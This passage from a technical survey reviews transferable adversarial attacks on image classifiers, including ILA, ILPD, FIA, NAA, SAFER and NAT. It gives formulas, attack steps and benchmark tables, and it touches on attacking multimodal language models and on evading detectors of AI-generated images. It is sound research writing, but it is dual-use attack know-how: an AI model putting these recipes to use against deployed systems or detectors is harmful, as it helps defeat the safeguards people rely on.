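The successor replaces the single target image with a model of the whole class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, train a small auxiliary classifier for each class at a chosen layer. It has two hidden layers of 200 neurons and estimates the probability that an activation came from an image of that class. Their Feature Distribution Attack (unrelated to the Feature Disruptive Attack, although both papers abbreviate the name to FDA) raises this probability for the target class $t$. The best variant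 also rewards displacement from the clean activation:

$$\max_\delta\ p\big(t \mid h_j(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|h_j(x+\delta)-h_j(x)\|_2}{\|h_j(x)\|_2} .$$

The weight $\eta$ is one millionth, so the second term probably matters mostly once the auxiliary classifier is almost certain. Another variant subtracts the probability of the original class.

The table gives targeted success on ImageNet at 16/255, with target classes drawn at random from all 1,000.

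| Source and target | Momentum, output loss | Target class only | With original class subtracted | With displacement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | 1.4% | 15.5% | 21.7% | 29.0% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 18.1% | 23.4% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 12.6% | 15.9% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 10.2% | 15.9% |

VGG-19 was a poor source. In tests with ten classes its best layer gave an average targeted success of 2.3%, against 34% for DenseNet-121.

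These were the best published results of their kind in 2020, but the output-loss baselines of that time were weak. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 study that found earlier work had stopped targeted attacks after too few steps. With enough steps, even the ordinary iterative attack transferred well when combined with simple transfer methods, and a loss that just raises the target class's logit did even better. The Activation Attack and its baseline had run for ten steps, while Wang and colleagues now allow 300 for targeted attacks.

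The successor also requires a lot of computation, since covering every ImageNet class takes 1,000 auxiliary classifiers per layer. *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) mentions a later extension that combines several layers with cross-entropy. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) classifies the approach as resource-intensive and notes that attacks that simply iterate on one image have received more attention.

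### The Intermediate Level Attack

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) needs neither a target image nor extra classifiers. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from an adversarial image that some other attack has already produced and use it as a hint:

1. Run an ordinary attack for ten steps to get an image $x'$.
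2. Record how far it moved the chosen layer, $\Delta' = h_j(x') - h_j(x)$. This displacement is the guide.
3. Go back to the clean image and take ten new gradient-sign steps within the same budget. Each step raises the projection of the new displacement $\Delta'' = h_j(x'') - h_j(x)$ on the guide.

Since the guide's length is fixed, raising the projection means raising a dot product:

$$\max_{x''}\ \Delta''\cdot\Delta' .$$

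Its gradient at the clean image is $J_j(x)^\top\Delta'$, which is generally not zero, so the attack needs no random start.

The reasoning behind the second stage is that the first attack's direction transfers better than random noise but is probably not the best one, so following that direction less closely in exchange for a larger disturbance should improve transfer. This trade is possible in a hidden layer, where two perturbations of the same pixel size can move the activations by very different amounts, but not in the pixels, where the budget caps the size of the change.

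Take a layer with two activations and a guide $\Delta' = (2, 1)$. Suppose the second stage can reach three displacements within the budget:

| New displacement | Length | Cosine with the guide | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,\ 1.5)$ | 3.35 | 1.00 | 7.5 |
| $(4,\ 0)$ | 4.00 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| $(0,\ 6)$ | 6.00 | 0.45 | 6.0 |

The displacement $(4, 0)$ ranks first under the projection loss. Although it deviates from the guide's direction, it extends slightly further along that direction than $(3, 1.5)$, which is exactly aligned with the guide and 1.5 times as long as the guide. The longest displacement ranks lower because it points mostly in a different direction.

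A second version, the flexible loss, lets the attacker set the trade-off between size and direction with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\|\Delta''\|_2}{\|\Delta'\|_2} + \frac{\Delta''\cdot\Delta'}{\|\Delta''\|_2\,\|\Delta'\|_2} .$$

(The last denominator in the 2019 paper has the wrong length, but the algorithm in the 2018 version has the correct one.) In the example, $\alpha = 0.2$ selects $(3, 1.5)$, $\alpha = 0.4$ selects $(4, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$ selects $(0, 6)$. With a well-chosen $\alpha$, the flexible loss lowered the target models' accuracy by about one point more than the projection loss did. The best $\alpha$ differed between models, though, and an attacker who can't test on the target has no obvious way to find it.

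The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of about 4/255. The table shows the accuracy of three target models under attacks computed on ResNet-18, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack. The attacks without ILA ran for 20 steps, to match the total when ten steps of an attack are followed by ten steps of ILA.

| Target model | Gradient-sign steps | With ILA | Momentum | Momentum with ILA |
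|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet-18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 37.7% |

ILA gained 17 to 23 points over plain gradient-sign steps, but only 3 to 7 over momentum, which doesn't use the hidden layers. As with LAFEAT on a single model, how much the hidden layer appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. The gains were larger still (33 to 45 points) when the first stage was Carlini and Wagner's attack or DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest class boundary. But both attacks look for small perturbations, and these hardly transferred before ILA was applied.

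On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the source model, with a perturbation budget of 0.06, and tested ILA after two stronger first-stage attacks. One was TAP (Transferable Adversarial Perturbations), an older attack that pushes the activations of all layers away from their clean values. It reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 21.5%, and ILA lowered this to 16.3%. The other attack randomly resizes and pads the image at every step. It reduced accuracy to 50.2%, and ILA lowered this to 26.7%.

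### Picking the layer from the source model alone

ILA works far better at some layers than at others, and the attacker can't try them all on an unseen target. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the source model:

1. Run ILA once for each candidate layer.
2. For each run, compute the ratio $\|\Delta''\|_2 / \|\Delta'\|_2$ at every layer of the source model. It measures how much the second stage enlarged the disturbance there.
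3. Plot the ratio against depth. The curve usually peaks at the layer under attack.
4. Choose the latest layer whose run still shows a peak.

A peak means that the layer could be disturbed more than the first attack had disturbed it. With gradient-sign steps as the first stage, the rule picked the best layer for three of the four source models. On GoogLeNet it picked the tenth of 13 candidates instead of the fourth, which was best, but the results for the two layers differed by at most 1.3 points.

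Reading a peak off a graph involves some judgement. The 2018 version of the work used the flexible loss and chose a different layer of DenseNet-121, which was up to 1.4 points worse than the best layer.

### Learning from every step of the first attack

ILA keeps only the end point of its first stage. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use the whole path. At each step $t$ they record the displacement $\Delta_t$ and the output loss $l_t$, then fit a linear model that predicts the loss from the displacement:

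$$\min_w\ \sum_t \big(w\cdot\Delta_t - l_t\big)^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2 .$$

This is ridge regression, in which $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small. The second stage maximises $w\cdot\Delta''$, so the fitted $w$ replaces the guide. A layer may have hundreds of thousands of activations, but an algebraic identity reduces the computation to inverting a matrix with one row per step of the path, which has only about ten steps.

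The regression made little difference to the success rate. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the direction of $w$ approaches that of $\sum_t l_t\,\Delta_t$, an average of the displacements weighted by their losses. On CIFAR-100, this average gave 79.38% success, compared with 79.55% for the best $\lambda$. Li and colleagues used this average in their main experiments.

Their ImageNet tests used ResNet-50 as the source, ten other networks as targets, and a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Both hidden-layer methods ran for 100 steps in the second stage. The table shows the average success rate across the ten targets.

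| First stage | Alone | With ILA | With the weighted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign steps | 25.25% | 56.45% | 60.42% |
| PGD | 29.01% | 57.64% | 60.79% |
| Momentum | 34.85% | 54.36% | 57.54% |
| TAP | 42.88% | 62.93% | 64.21% |

The new method beat ILA by one to four points here. At a budget of 0.1, with gradient-sign steps run first, the two were almost level at about 95%. Momentum transferred better than gradient-sign steps when used alone, but worked less well as the first stage. The 2019 CIFAR-10 results show the same reversal.

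The effect of the first stage's length gives some support to the overfitting account. Without a second stage, more gradient-sign steps improved transfer. But ILA worked best when guided by the image after about ten steps, and its success fell steadily as the first stage ran longer. The later steps seem to turn the displacement towards peculiarities of the source model.

### Merging the two stages

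In the two-dimensional example, the projection loss produced a displacement with a cosine of 0.89 to its guide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that real ILA perturbations deviate from their guides by about as much, with a cosine of roughly 0.90, and that this deviation weakens transfer. They tested this on two CIFAR-10 networks with identical early layers and different later ones. Shorter displacements exactly along the guide raised the second network's loss more than ILA's longer ones did.

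Simply stretching the guide won't work, because there may be no image within the budget that produces the stretched activation. Their method, ILPD, therefore shrinks the displacement during the attack and makes the attack succeed anyway. With $\ell$ for the output loss as a function of the layer's activation, it solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\Big(h_j(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big(h_j(x+\delta) - h_j(x)\big),\ y\Big).$$

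With $\gamma = 10$, the later layers receive the clean activation plus a tenth of the displacement. When this reduced displacement raises the loss, the full displacement points in the same direction and is ten times as long. The attack runs in one stage and has no separate guide to deviate from. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary output-loss attack.

The ImageNet experiment used ResNet-50 as the source, 13 target models, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps.

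| Attack | Average success on 13 targets |
|---|---|
| Gradient-sign steps | 22.36% |
| Momentum | 28.57% |
| Random resizing and padding | 46.88% |
| Improved version of the weighted-path attack | 46.99% |
| ILPD | 57.06% |

ILPD beat the next best method by ten points, but the improved two-stage attack only matched random resizing and padding, an output-loss attack with no hidden-layer objective. Combining ILPD with resizing raised its success rate to 63.23%, so the two methods must help in partly different ways. ILPD also added random noise to the clean image at every step, to match the random transformations in its closest competitors, so plain gradient-sign steps are not an exact control for it.

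ILPD still transferred unevenly, fooling DenseNet-121 on 90.68% of images but four vision transformers on only 20% to 27%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, its success rate was 11.42%, compared with 9.10% for gradient-sign steps. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 as the source model and a perturbation budget of 4/255, its average success rate was 62.82%, compared with 58.94% for the two-stage attack.

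### A rival explanation

The 2023 paper also suggests a reason such attacks might transfer that has less to do with shared features. An adversarial image soon fools the source model completely, while the target model still gives the correct class a fairly high probability. From then on, the two models' gradients point in different directions, so the source's gradient becomes a poor guide for attacking the target.

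Li and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. They computed the source's gradient as usual but substituted the target's class probabilities, or the on-off states of the target's later neurons. Either substitution improved transfer considerably. A real attacker can't do this, but ILPD has a similar effect. By the chain rule its gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,J_j(x+\delta)^\top\,\nabla_{h_j}\ell\,(\tilde h,\ y),$$

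where $\tilde h$ is the shrunken activation. The early layers' derivatives come from the attacked image, while the later layers' derivatives come from an activation close to the clean one, where the source is not yet badly wrong. They argue that ILA does much the same, since its guide roughly follows the loss gradient at the clean activation. That step is loose, because a displacement can raise the loss without being parallel to the gradient.

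On this account, a hidden-layer attack transfers better because it does not optimize through the source model's later layers, and so avoids perturbations that fool only that model. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on how much the choice of layer should matter.

### Why the middle is often best

The 2018 tests of ILA give the clearest layer-by-layer results. They used the flexible loss on ResNet-18 and the same CIFAR-10 budget as before. The table again shows accuracy after the attack.

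| Layer attacked | ResNet-18 (source) | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| First normalisation | 12.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| Block group 1 | 15.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Block group 2 | 12.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Block group 3 | 7.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Block group 4 | 5.5% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
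| Logits | 6.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| None (gradient-sign steps) | 3.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

All three targets were most vulnerable to the attack on block group 3. The attack on group 4, the last group, lost nearly all of the gain in transfer, although it was stronger on the source model. The hypothesis predicts this drop if ResNet-18's features become specific to that model in the last group. The early layers fit the hypothesis less well, because attacking the first convolution transferred better than attacking group 1.

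Huang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They measured the angle between the first attack's displacement and a displacement that fools all four of their networks. This angle shrinks towards the output, so the first attack's displacement is a better guide in deeper layers. The layers that remain after the attacked one are also closer to linear as depth increases, which suits an objective that pushes in one straight direction. Near the output, this linearity becomes a drawback, because the source network's class boundary there is exactly flat, while the boundary that many networks would agree on presumably is not.

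Two experiments support these explanations. The first used the perturbation that fools all four networks as the guide, and transfer improved a great deal in early layers but little in late ones. This test was partly circular, because the result was measured on the same four networks. The second added extra layers before the output, and transfer fell less steeply in late layers if the added layers were nonlinear.

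Inkawhich and colleagues used the Feature Distribution Attack's auxiliary classifiers to measure how much each attack raised the target class's probability at every layer of the source and target models. Attacks on the source model's last layers raised it mostly at the end of that model, and not necessarily in the target model. Attacks on the best layer raised it throughout both models. Attacks on early layers caused many errors but seldom produced the target class, so the disturbance carried through the network without keeping its direction. The best layer also came just before the auxiliary classifiers began to agree closely with the source model's output. The researchers interpret this as the point where features become specific to the model rather than general to the task, though the evidence is a correlation across three networks.

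The best layers are only loosely in the middle of the network, and their depth varies with the source model, the dataset and the attack. The Feature Distribution Attack did best at the 12th of ResNet-50's 16 blocks and the 14th of VGG-19's 16 convolutions, while ILA's target on Inception-v3 was an early convolution. The Activation Attack favoured deep layers of DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 but early and middle ones on ImageNet. The best depth seems to vary much less with the target model. In both studies led by Inkawhich, the curves across layers had the same shape whichever network was attacked, so an attacker can look for the best layer using a second model of their own.

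ILPD is an exception. On ImageNet, its average success rate was above 53% when applied at any of the first 11 positions in ResNet-50, including the first layer, which was better than every competitor. The choice of layer should have mattered more if the attacker had to find the last shared layer, so the result fits the gradient-based explanation better.

### Re-tests and newer attacks, 2025–2026

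The two-stage attacks have done poorly in later re-tests. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), ILA averaged 25.5% over 18 models and defences, including the source, and ILPD averaged 55.7%. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ILA roughly matched the plain momentum attack and the weighted-path version did slightly worse, while ILPD was more than 20 points ahead. The benchmark runs untargeted attacks for ten steps by default, whereas the second stage ran for 100 in the 2020 paper, which may account for part of the difference. The large gains first reported for ILA seem to depend on weak baselines and high step counts.

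Later work gives more support to the finding that transfer depends on the choice of layer. *NAT* (2025), which goes on to attack individual neurons, also finds that this choice is critical and that the best layer depends on the source model. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) extends the finding to networks that classify 3D point clouds. With DGCNN as the source model, attacks on its second convolution transferred best.

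Newer attacks tend to combine hidden-layer information with other techniques. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attack classifiers of images with many colour bands by adding a feature-distance loss to cross-entropy and randomly transforming blocks of the image. They report better transfer than earlier attacks on three datasets.

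*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to multimodal large language models, which take images as well as text. Attacks on these models usually steer the final embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole image, towards a chosen target. The paper argues that using only the final embedding limits transfer, so it adds intermediate layers from several source models. It ranks these layers by how well each one's gradient agrees with the overall gradient, then picks high-ranking layers that are not too close together. Like ILA's rule, this method uses only the source models, but it chooses again at each stage of the attack and picks several layers instead of one.

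## Transfer experiments that single out individual neurons

The attacks in the previous section push a whole layer's activations regardless of what each one does. Other transfer attacks weight each activation separately, so that the perturbation focuses on those that matter most to the prediction. In the papers that introduced them, these attacks transferred far better than the plain momentum attack. It is less certain that the gain comes from singling out neurons, because the best-known of these attacks amount to pushing the layer in a single direction, much as ILA does.

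### Why equal weights can waste the budget

An attack that maximises the distance $\|h_j(x+\delta)-h_j(x)\|$ counts every activation equally, and the distance grows whether an activation rises or falls. But some activations raise the score of the correct class and others lower it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* that the attacker should reduce the supporting activations and increase the opposing ones.

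*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) applies the overfitting argument to the activations within one layer. Some activations respond to faint patterns unrelated to the object in the photograph. Disturbing them wastes part of the perturbation budget because other networks may never have learned those patterns.

### Weights from masked copies

Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) measures importance by the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each activation. On the clean image this gradient is noisy, with large values well away from the object. FIA therefore averages it over damaged copies of the image. The object survives the damage but fine details change from copy to copy, so gradients that depend on those details should largely cancel. The attack runs as follows:

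1. Make 30 copies of the clean image, blanking out each pixel with a probability of 0.3.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the activations of layer $j$.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and rescale the sum to length 1. The result is the list of weights $w$.
4. Starting from the clean image, take ten gradient-sign steps with momentum to solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ w\cdot h_j(x+\delta).$$

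Activations with positive weights go down and those with negative weights go up. The weights stay fixed throughout.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the average success rate on six undefended target models. Both layer-wide attacks used the same layer as FIA.

| Source model | Momentum | Plain feature distance | Feature Disruptive Attack | Output loss with resizing and patch-wise noise | FIA |
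|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37% | 44% | 33% | 61% | 74% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 47% | 57% | 53% | 65% | 74% |
| ResNet-152 | 65% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 87% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 74% | 79% | 91% | 96% |

FIA beat the plain feature distance by 17 to 30 points and the best output-loss attack by 2 to 13. The Feature Disruptive Attack was probably at a disadvantage, since Ganeshan and colleagues designed it to disrupt every layer at once. FIA also had two advantages. Its weights take 30 extra gradient computations, three times the attack's ten steps, and the researchers chose the layer and the masking rate by checking results on target models. A masking rate of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best against ordinary networks, and about 0.1 against adversarially trained ones.

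The rival explanation for ILPD's success could also apply to FIA. FIA's gradient with respect to the pixels is $J_j(x+\delta)^\top w$, so the later layers affect it only through $w$. Since $w$ is computed from copies of the clean image, the attack never optimises through later layers that it has already fooled. That alone might improve transfer, regardless of how well the weights measure importance.

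An ablation by Wang, Guo and colleagues partly separates the two effects by comparing the plain distance, weights from the clean image's own gradient, and the averaged weights. The clean image's gradient also stays fixed during the attack, yet the averaged weights did much better in every case plotted. Averaging must therefore help in itself, though this doesn't prove that it finds features of the object.

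### Contributions along a path from a black image

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes near one image. If an activation has already pushed the output as high as it can, a small change in the activation has no effect, so its gradient is zero however much it contributed. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) of Zhang, Wu and colleagues is meant to capture the activation's whole contribution.

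Take a path that starts at a black image and brightens steadily until it reaches $x$, so that $x_\alpha = \alpha x$ with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Let $F$ be the output and $h_k$ one activation in the chosen layer. The chain rule splits the total change in the output into one contribution per activation:

$$F(x)-F(0)=\sum_k A_k, \qquad A_k=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}(x_\alpha)\,\frac{dh_k(x_\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

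At each point on the path, the formula multiplies the activation's rate of change by the output's sensitivity to the activation. The contributions add up exactly to the change in the output, whichever layer the attacker picks.

In practice a sum over 30 images along the path replaces the integral. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues, computing the second factor by backpropagation, separately for each activation, would take nearly a million gradient computations per image on the path. They avoid this by assuming that the two factors are uncorrelated along the path. The average of the product then equals the product of the averages:

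$$A_k \approx \big(h_k(x)-h_k(0)\big)\cdot \bar g_k, \qquad \bar g_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\Big(\frac{m}{n}\,x\Big).$$

One backward pass per image gives the gradients for all the activations together.

They justify the assumption by saying that a network's earlier and later layers are independent. That is doubtful, because both factors depend on the same brightening image. The computation it saves is also less important than it looks, because the second factor is the activation's rate of change along the path. An attacker could estimate that from the difference in activation between neighbouring images, using forward passes the method already makes. They suggest that the approximation itself helps transfer by ignoring how the source's earlier and later layers fit together, but their ablations don't compare it with the exact contributions.

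### Three neurons, three choices

Suppose three neurons with activations $a$, $b$ and $c$ determine the correct class's logit:

$$z_y = 0.1a + b + 3\min(c,\,2).$$

The last term stops growing once $c$ reaches 2. All three activations are proportional to the image's brightness, so they are zero for a black image. The strongest wrong class has a fixed logit of 6.5. For simplicity, the budget is enough to lower only one neuron, by the amount in the second row.

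| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the clean image | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Largest drop within the budget | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient at the clean image | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Contribution along the path | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Correct class's logit after the drop | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

The contributions add up to 8.5, the logit of the clean image. A distance attack targets A because it can move furthest. An attack weighted by the clean gradient targets B, which has the largest product of gradient and possible drop (1, compared with 0.5 for A and 0 for C). An attribution-based attack targets C, and it is the only one of the three that lowers the logit below 6.5 and causes an error.

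Masking may not reveal neuron C. If its activation is proportional to the number of visible pixels, masking 30% of them lowers $c$ to about 2.8, where the gradient is still zero, so FIA would select B.

Attribution can also be wrong. If the budget allowed $c$ to fall only from 4 to 3, the logit would not change, and B would be the right choice. A black image is far outside any normal budget, so a neuron's contribution along the path may be a poor guide to what a small perturbation can do. Attribution is easier to justify when the aim is transfer. Another network's response to the same feature might level off at 5 instead of 2, and lowering $c$ to 3 would then reduce that network's logit even though the source's logit stayed the same.

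### What attribution adds in practice

NAA was designed to treat positive and negative contributions differently, and large ones differently from small ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried five functions for transforming the contributions, from logarithms to exponentials, and several weights for the negative ones. Leaving every contribution as it was worked best. The objective is then

$$\sum_k \big(h_k(x+\delta)-h_k(0)\big)\,\bar g_k .$$

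The activations of the black image are constant, so minimising this sum is the same as minimising $\bar g\cdot h_j(x+\delta)$. This is FIA's objective with different weights, because NAA averages gradients over dimmed copies of the image, while FIA averages them over masked copies.

In the original NAA paper's tests at 16/255, with four source models, NAA beat FIA by an average of 2 to 4 points on undefended targets and by 7 to 13 points on five adversarially trained ones. Luo, Ge and Wang (2025) compared the two attacks again in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*. With Inception-v3 as the source and three of the same adversarially trained targets, NAA's lead was about 7 points, compared with 13 in the original paper. NAA's scores hardly changed, but FIA's rose by nearly 6 points, possibly because Luo and colleagues used FIA's recommended masking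 rate of 0.1 for defended targets. With VGG-16 as the source, FIA beat NAA on every target.

### Adding fine texture to the weights

Luo and colleagues argue that masking and dimming mostly disturb an image's coarse content, while image networks also rely heavily on fine textures and edges. Their attack, SAFER, disturbs both before computing the weights:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 5 by 5 blocks and replace each block, with a probability of 0.1, by one from an image of another class.
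2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
3. Rotate the resulting grid of numbers by a random angle of up to 45 degrees, multiply it by 0.4 and add it to the original grid.
4. Convert the sum back into an image and compute the gradient at the chosen layer.
5. Repeat for 30 images, average the gradients and attack as in FIA.

The table shows average success on four undefended image networks, again at 16/255. Random Patch Attack is a variant of FIA that masks patches of several sizes.

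| Source model | Momentum | FIA | Random Patch Attack | NAA | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 38.7% | 76.8% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 82.5% |
| Inception-v4 | 47.9% | 69.0% | 73.4% | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 48.9% | 78.2% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 85.2% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

SAFER beat the next best attack by one to six points. Its images, computed on Inception-v3, also fooled five vision transformers an average of 51% of the time, compared with 47% for NAA and 17% for momentum. Some defences still stopped nearly all of SAFER's images. The attack succeeded only 6.8% of the time against a network that cleans images before classification.

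The ablation only partly supports the theory about texture. On Inception-v3, the frequency step alone reached about 75%, slightly below FIA's simple masking in the main test. Replacing blocks alone reached 65%, and combining the two reached 82%. Choosing a good mixture of damaged images seems to matter more than adding frequency information.

All these attacks are designed to produce any wrong class. *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that importance-weighted attacks are much less effective when the attacker wants a particular one. This is unsurprising, since identifying the activations that support "dog" doesn't show how to produce "aeroplane".

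### Detectors of AI-generated images

Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, applied the same approach to detectors of AI-generated images. Their attack, DuFIA, averages two sets of weights, one from dimmed copies of the image, as in NAA, and one from a copy with random changes to its frequencies. They computed perturbations on UnivFD at 8/255 and tested them on five other detectors. The table gives each detector's accuracy, averaged over 19 collections of images.

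| Detector | No attack | Momentum | FIA | DuFIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (source) | 80.2% | 21.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| Corvi | 59.2% | 51.4% | 50.9% | 49.5% |
| Cozz | 67.7% | 50.6% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| DRCT | 76.7% | 51.7% | 40.4% | 37.6% |
| Rajan | 59.9% | 55.1% | 54.9% | 54.7% |
| RINE | 86.1% | 38.6% | 39.9% | 37.7% |

All five target detectors were least accurate under DuFIA, but on four of them it beat the momentum attack by less than two points. Nearly all of its advantage came from the fifth, DRCT. On UnivFD itself, the momentum attack was slightly stronger. Two of the targets were already poor detectors before any attack, so there was little accuracy left to remove.

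JPEG compression, which social media sites often apply to uploads, partly reversed the attack's effect. On one collection of images, RINE's accuracy under DuFIA was 23.5%, but heavy compression raised it to 55.1%.

### One generator for each neuron

FIA and its successors assume that a plain distance between activations spreads the attack too evenly over a layer. *NAT* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. It examines LTP, an earlier attack that trains a generator network to turn any image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The training maximises the distance between clean and attacked activations at VGG-16's 18th layer, which has 512 neurons (channels).

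One neuron changed a great deal, a handful changed moderately, and about 424 of the 512 (83%) were largely unaffected. The researchers then synthesised one image for each of the eight neurons that changed most, designed to activate that neuron strongly. All eight images showed similar circular textures, and so did the perturbation, which looked nearly the same on every photograph.

These two criticisms of distance attacks are compatible, because equal weights in the objective don't produce equal changes. The attack mainly changes whatever is easiest to change, as with Khrulkov and Oseledets's singular vectors.

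NAT trains a separate generator for each neuron $k$, with the objective

$$\max\ \|h_{j,k}(x')-h_{j,k}(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $x'$ is the generator's output. Training 512 generators fully would take too long, so the researchers first trained each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet's training images. They tried the results on DenseNet-121, kept the 40 generators that transferred best, and trained those on the full set.

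The experiments tested 41 target models with 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table shows average fooling rates. With 10 or 40 attempts, an image counts as a success if any of its versions fools the target.

| Target models | Best earlier generator | NAT, 1 attempt | NAT, 10 attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
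| 7 vision transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

The single-attempt column is the fairest comparison, and NAT is clearly ahead there in all three groups, though it lost narrowly to an earlier generator on AlexNet and two of the transformers. The other two columns partly measure the benefit of trying again, since each earlier method had only one generator and one attempt. They also apply only if the attacker can see whether the target was fooled.

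Selection may explain part of the single-attempt result too. NAT used whichever of 512 generators performed best on DenseNet-121, while the earlier attacks involved no such selection. DenseNet-121 is also one of the 41 targets, but it can't have affected the averages much. When the researchers ranked the neurons using VGG-16 alone, the 40-attempt rates fell by only one to two points. This is weak evidence about a single attempt, which depends entirely on the neuron ranked first.

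The fooling rates across models suggest that some neurons are much better targets than others. One of the 40 generators was the best on 23 of the 41 models, though it did not rank first on DenseNet-121.

The researchers also tried NAT on nine classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars. Their average accuracy was 90.8% without an attack, 44.1% under the best earlier generator and 40.9% under NAT with one attempt. But on all three classifiers based on ResNet-50, an earlier generator lowered accuracy more than NAT did. The whole study used one layer of one source model, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the chosen neurons respond to similar patterns.

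### Activating more neurons does not find more errors

NAT's motivation is that disturbing a wider range of neurons should expose more weaknesses. Software engineers had already tried a similar idea. Software tests cannot find a bug in code they never run, so testers measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, applied coverage to neural networks. It altered images to activate more neurons and kept the images that fooled at least one of several similar networks. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, describe a surge of such coverage measures since then.

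Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above a threshold, after rescaling each layer's activations to lie between 0 and 1. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising it helps an attack. They added a penalty to PGD and to Carlini and Wagner's attack:

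$$\lambda\sum_l \mathrm{div}\big(h_l(x+\delta),\,U\big).$$

The term measures how far each chosen layer's activations are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which all activations are equal. A larger $\lambda$ creates a stronger push to activate inactive neurons. The researchers generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for eight networks.

The average attack success rate fell from 65% at $\lambda = 0$ to 53% at $\lambda = 1$, and kept falling to 35% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$. Across 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, coverage had a strong positive correlation with attack success in two, both on the same network, and a negative correlation in 33. A ResNet-56 showed moderate positive correlations in most settings.

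Some of the fall was to be expected, because any second goal competes with the output loss for the same perturbation. The correlations show that activating more neurons is a poor substitute for aiming at errors, but they are close to zero on average for most thresholds, so they don't show that coverage itself is harmful.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers took 30 correctly classified digits of each kind from MNIST and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images as eights. Ordinary eights already activate more neurons than other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make the network classify images as eights. When the researchers ran DeepXplore itself, it turned many driving scenes completely white.

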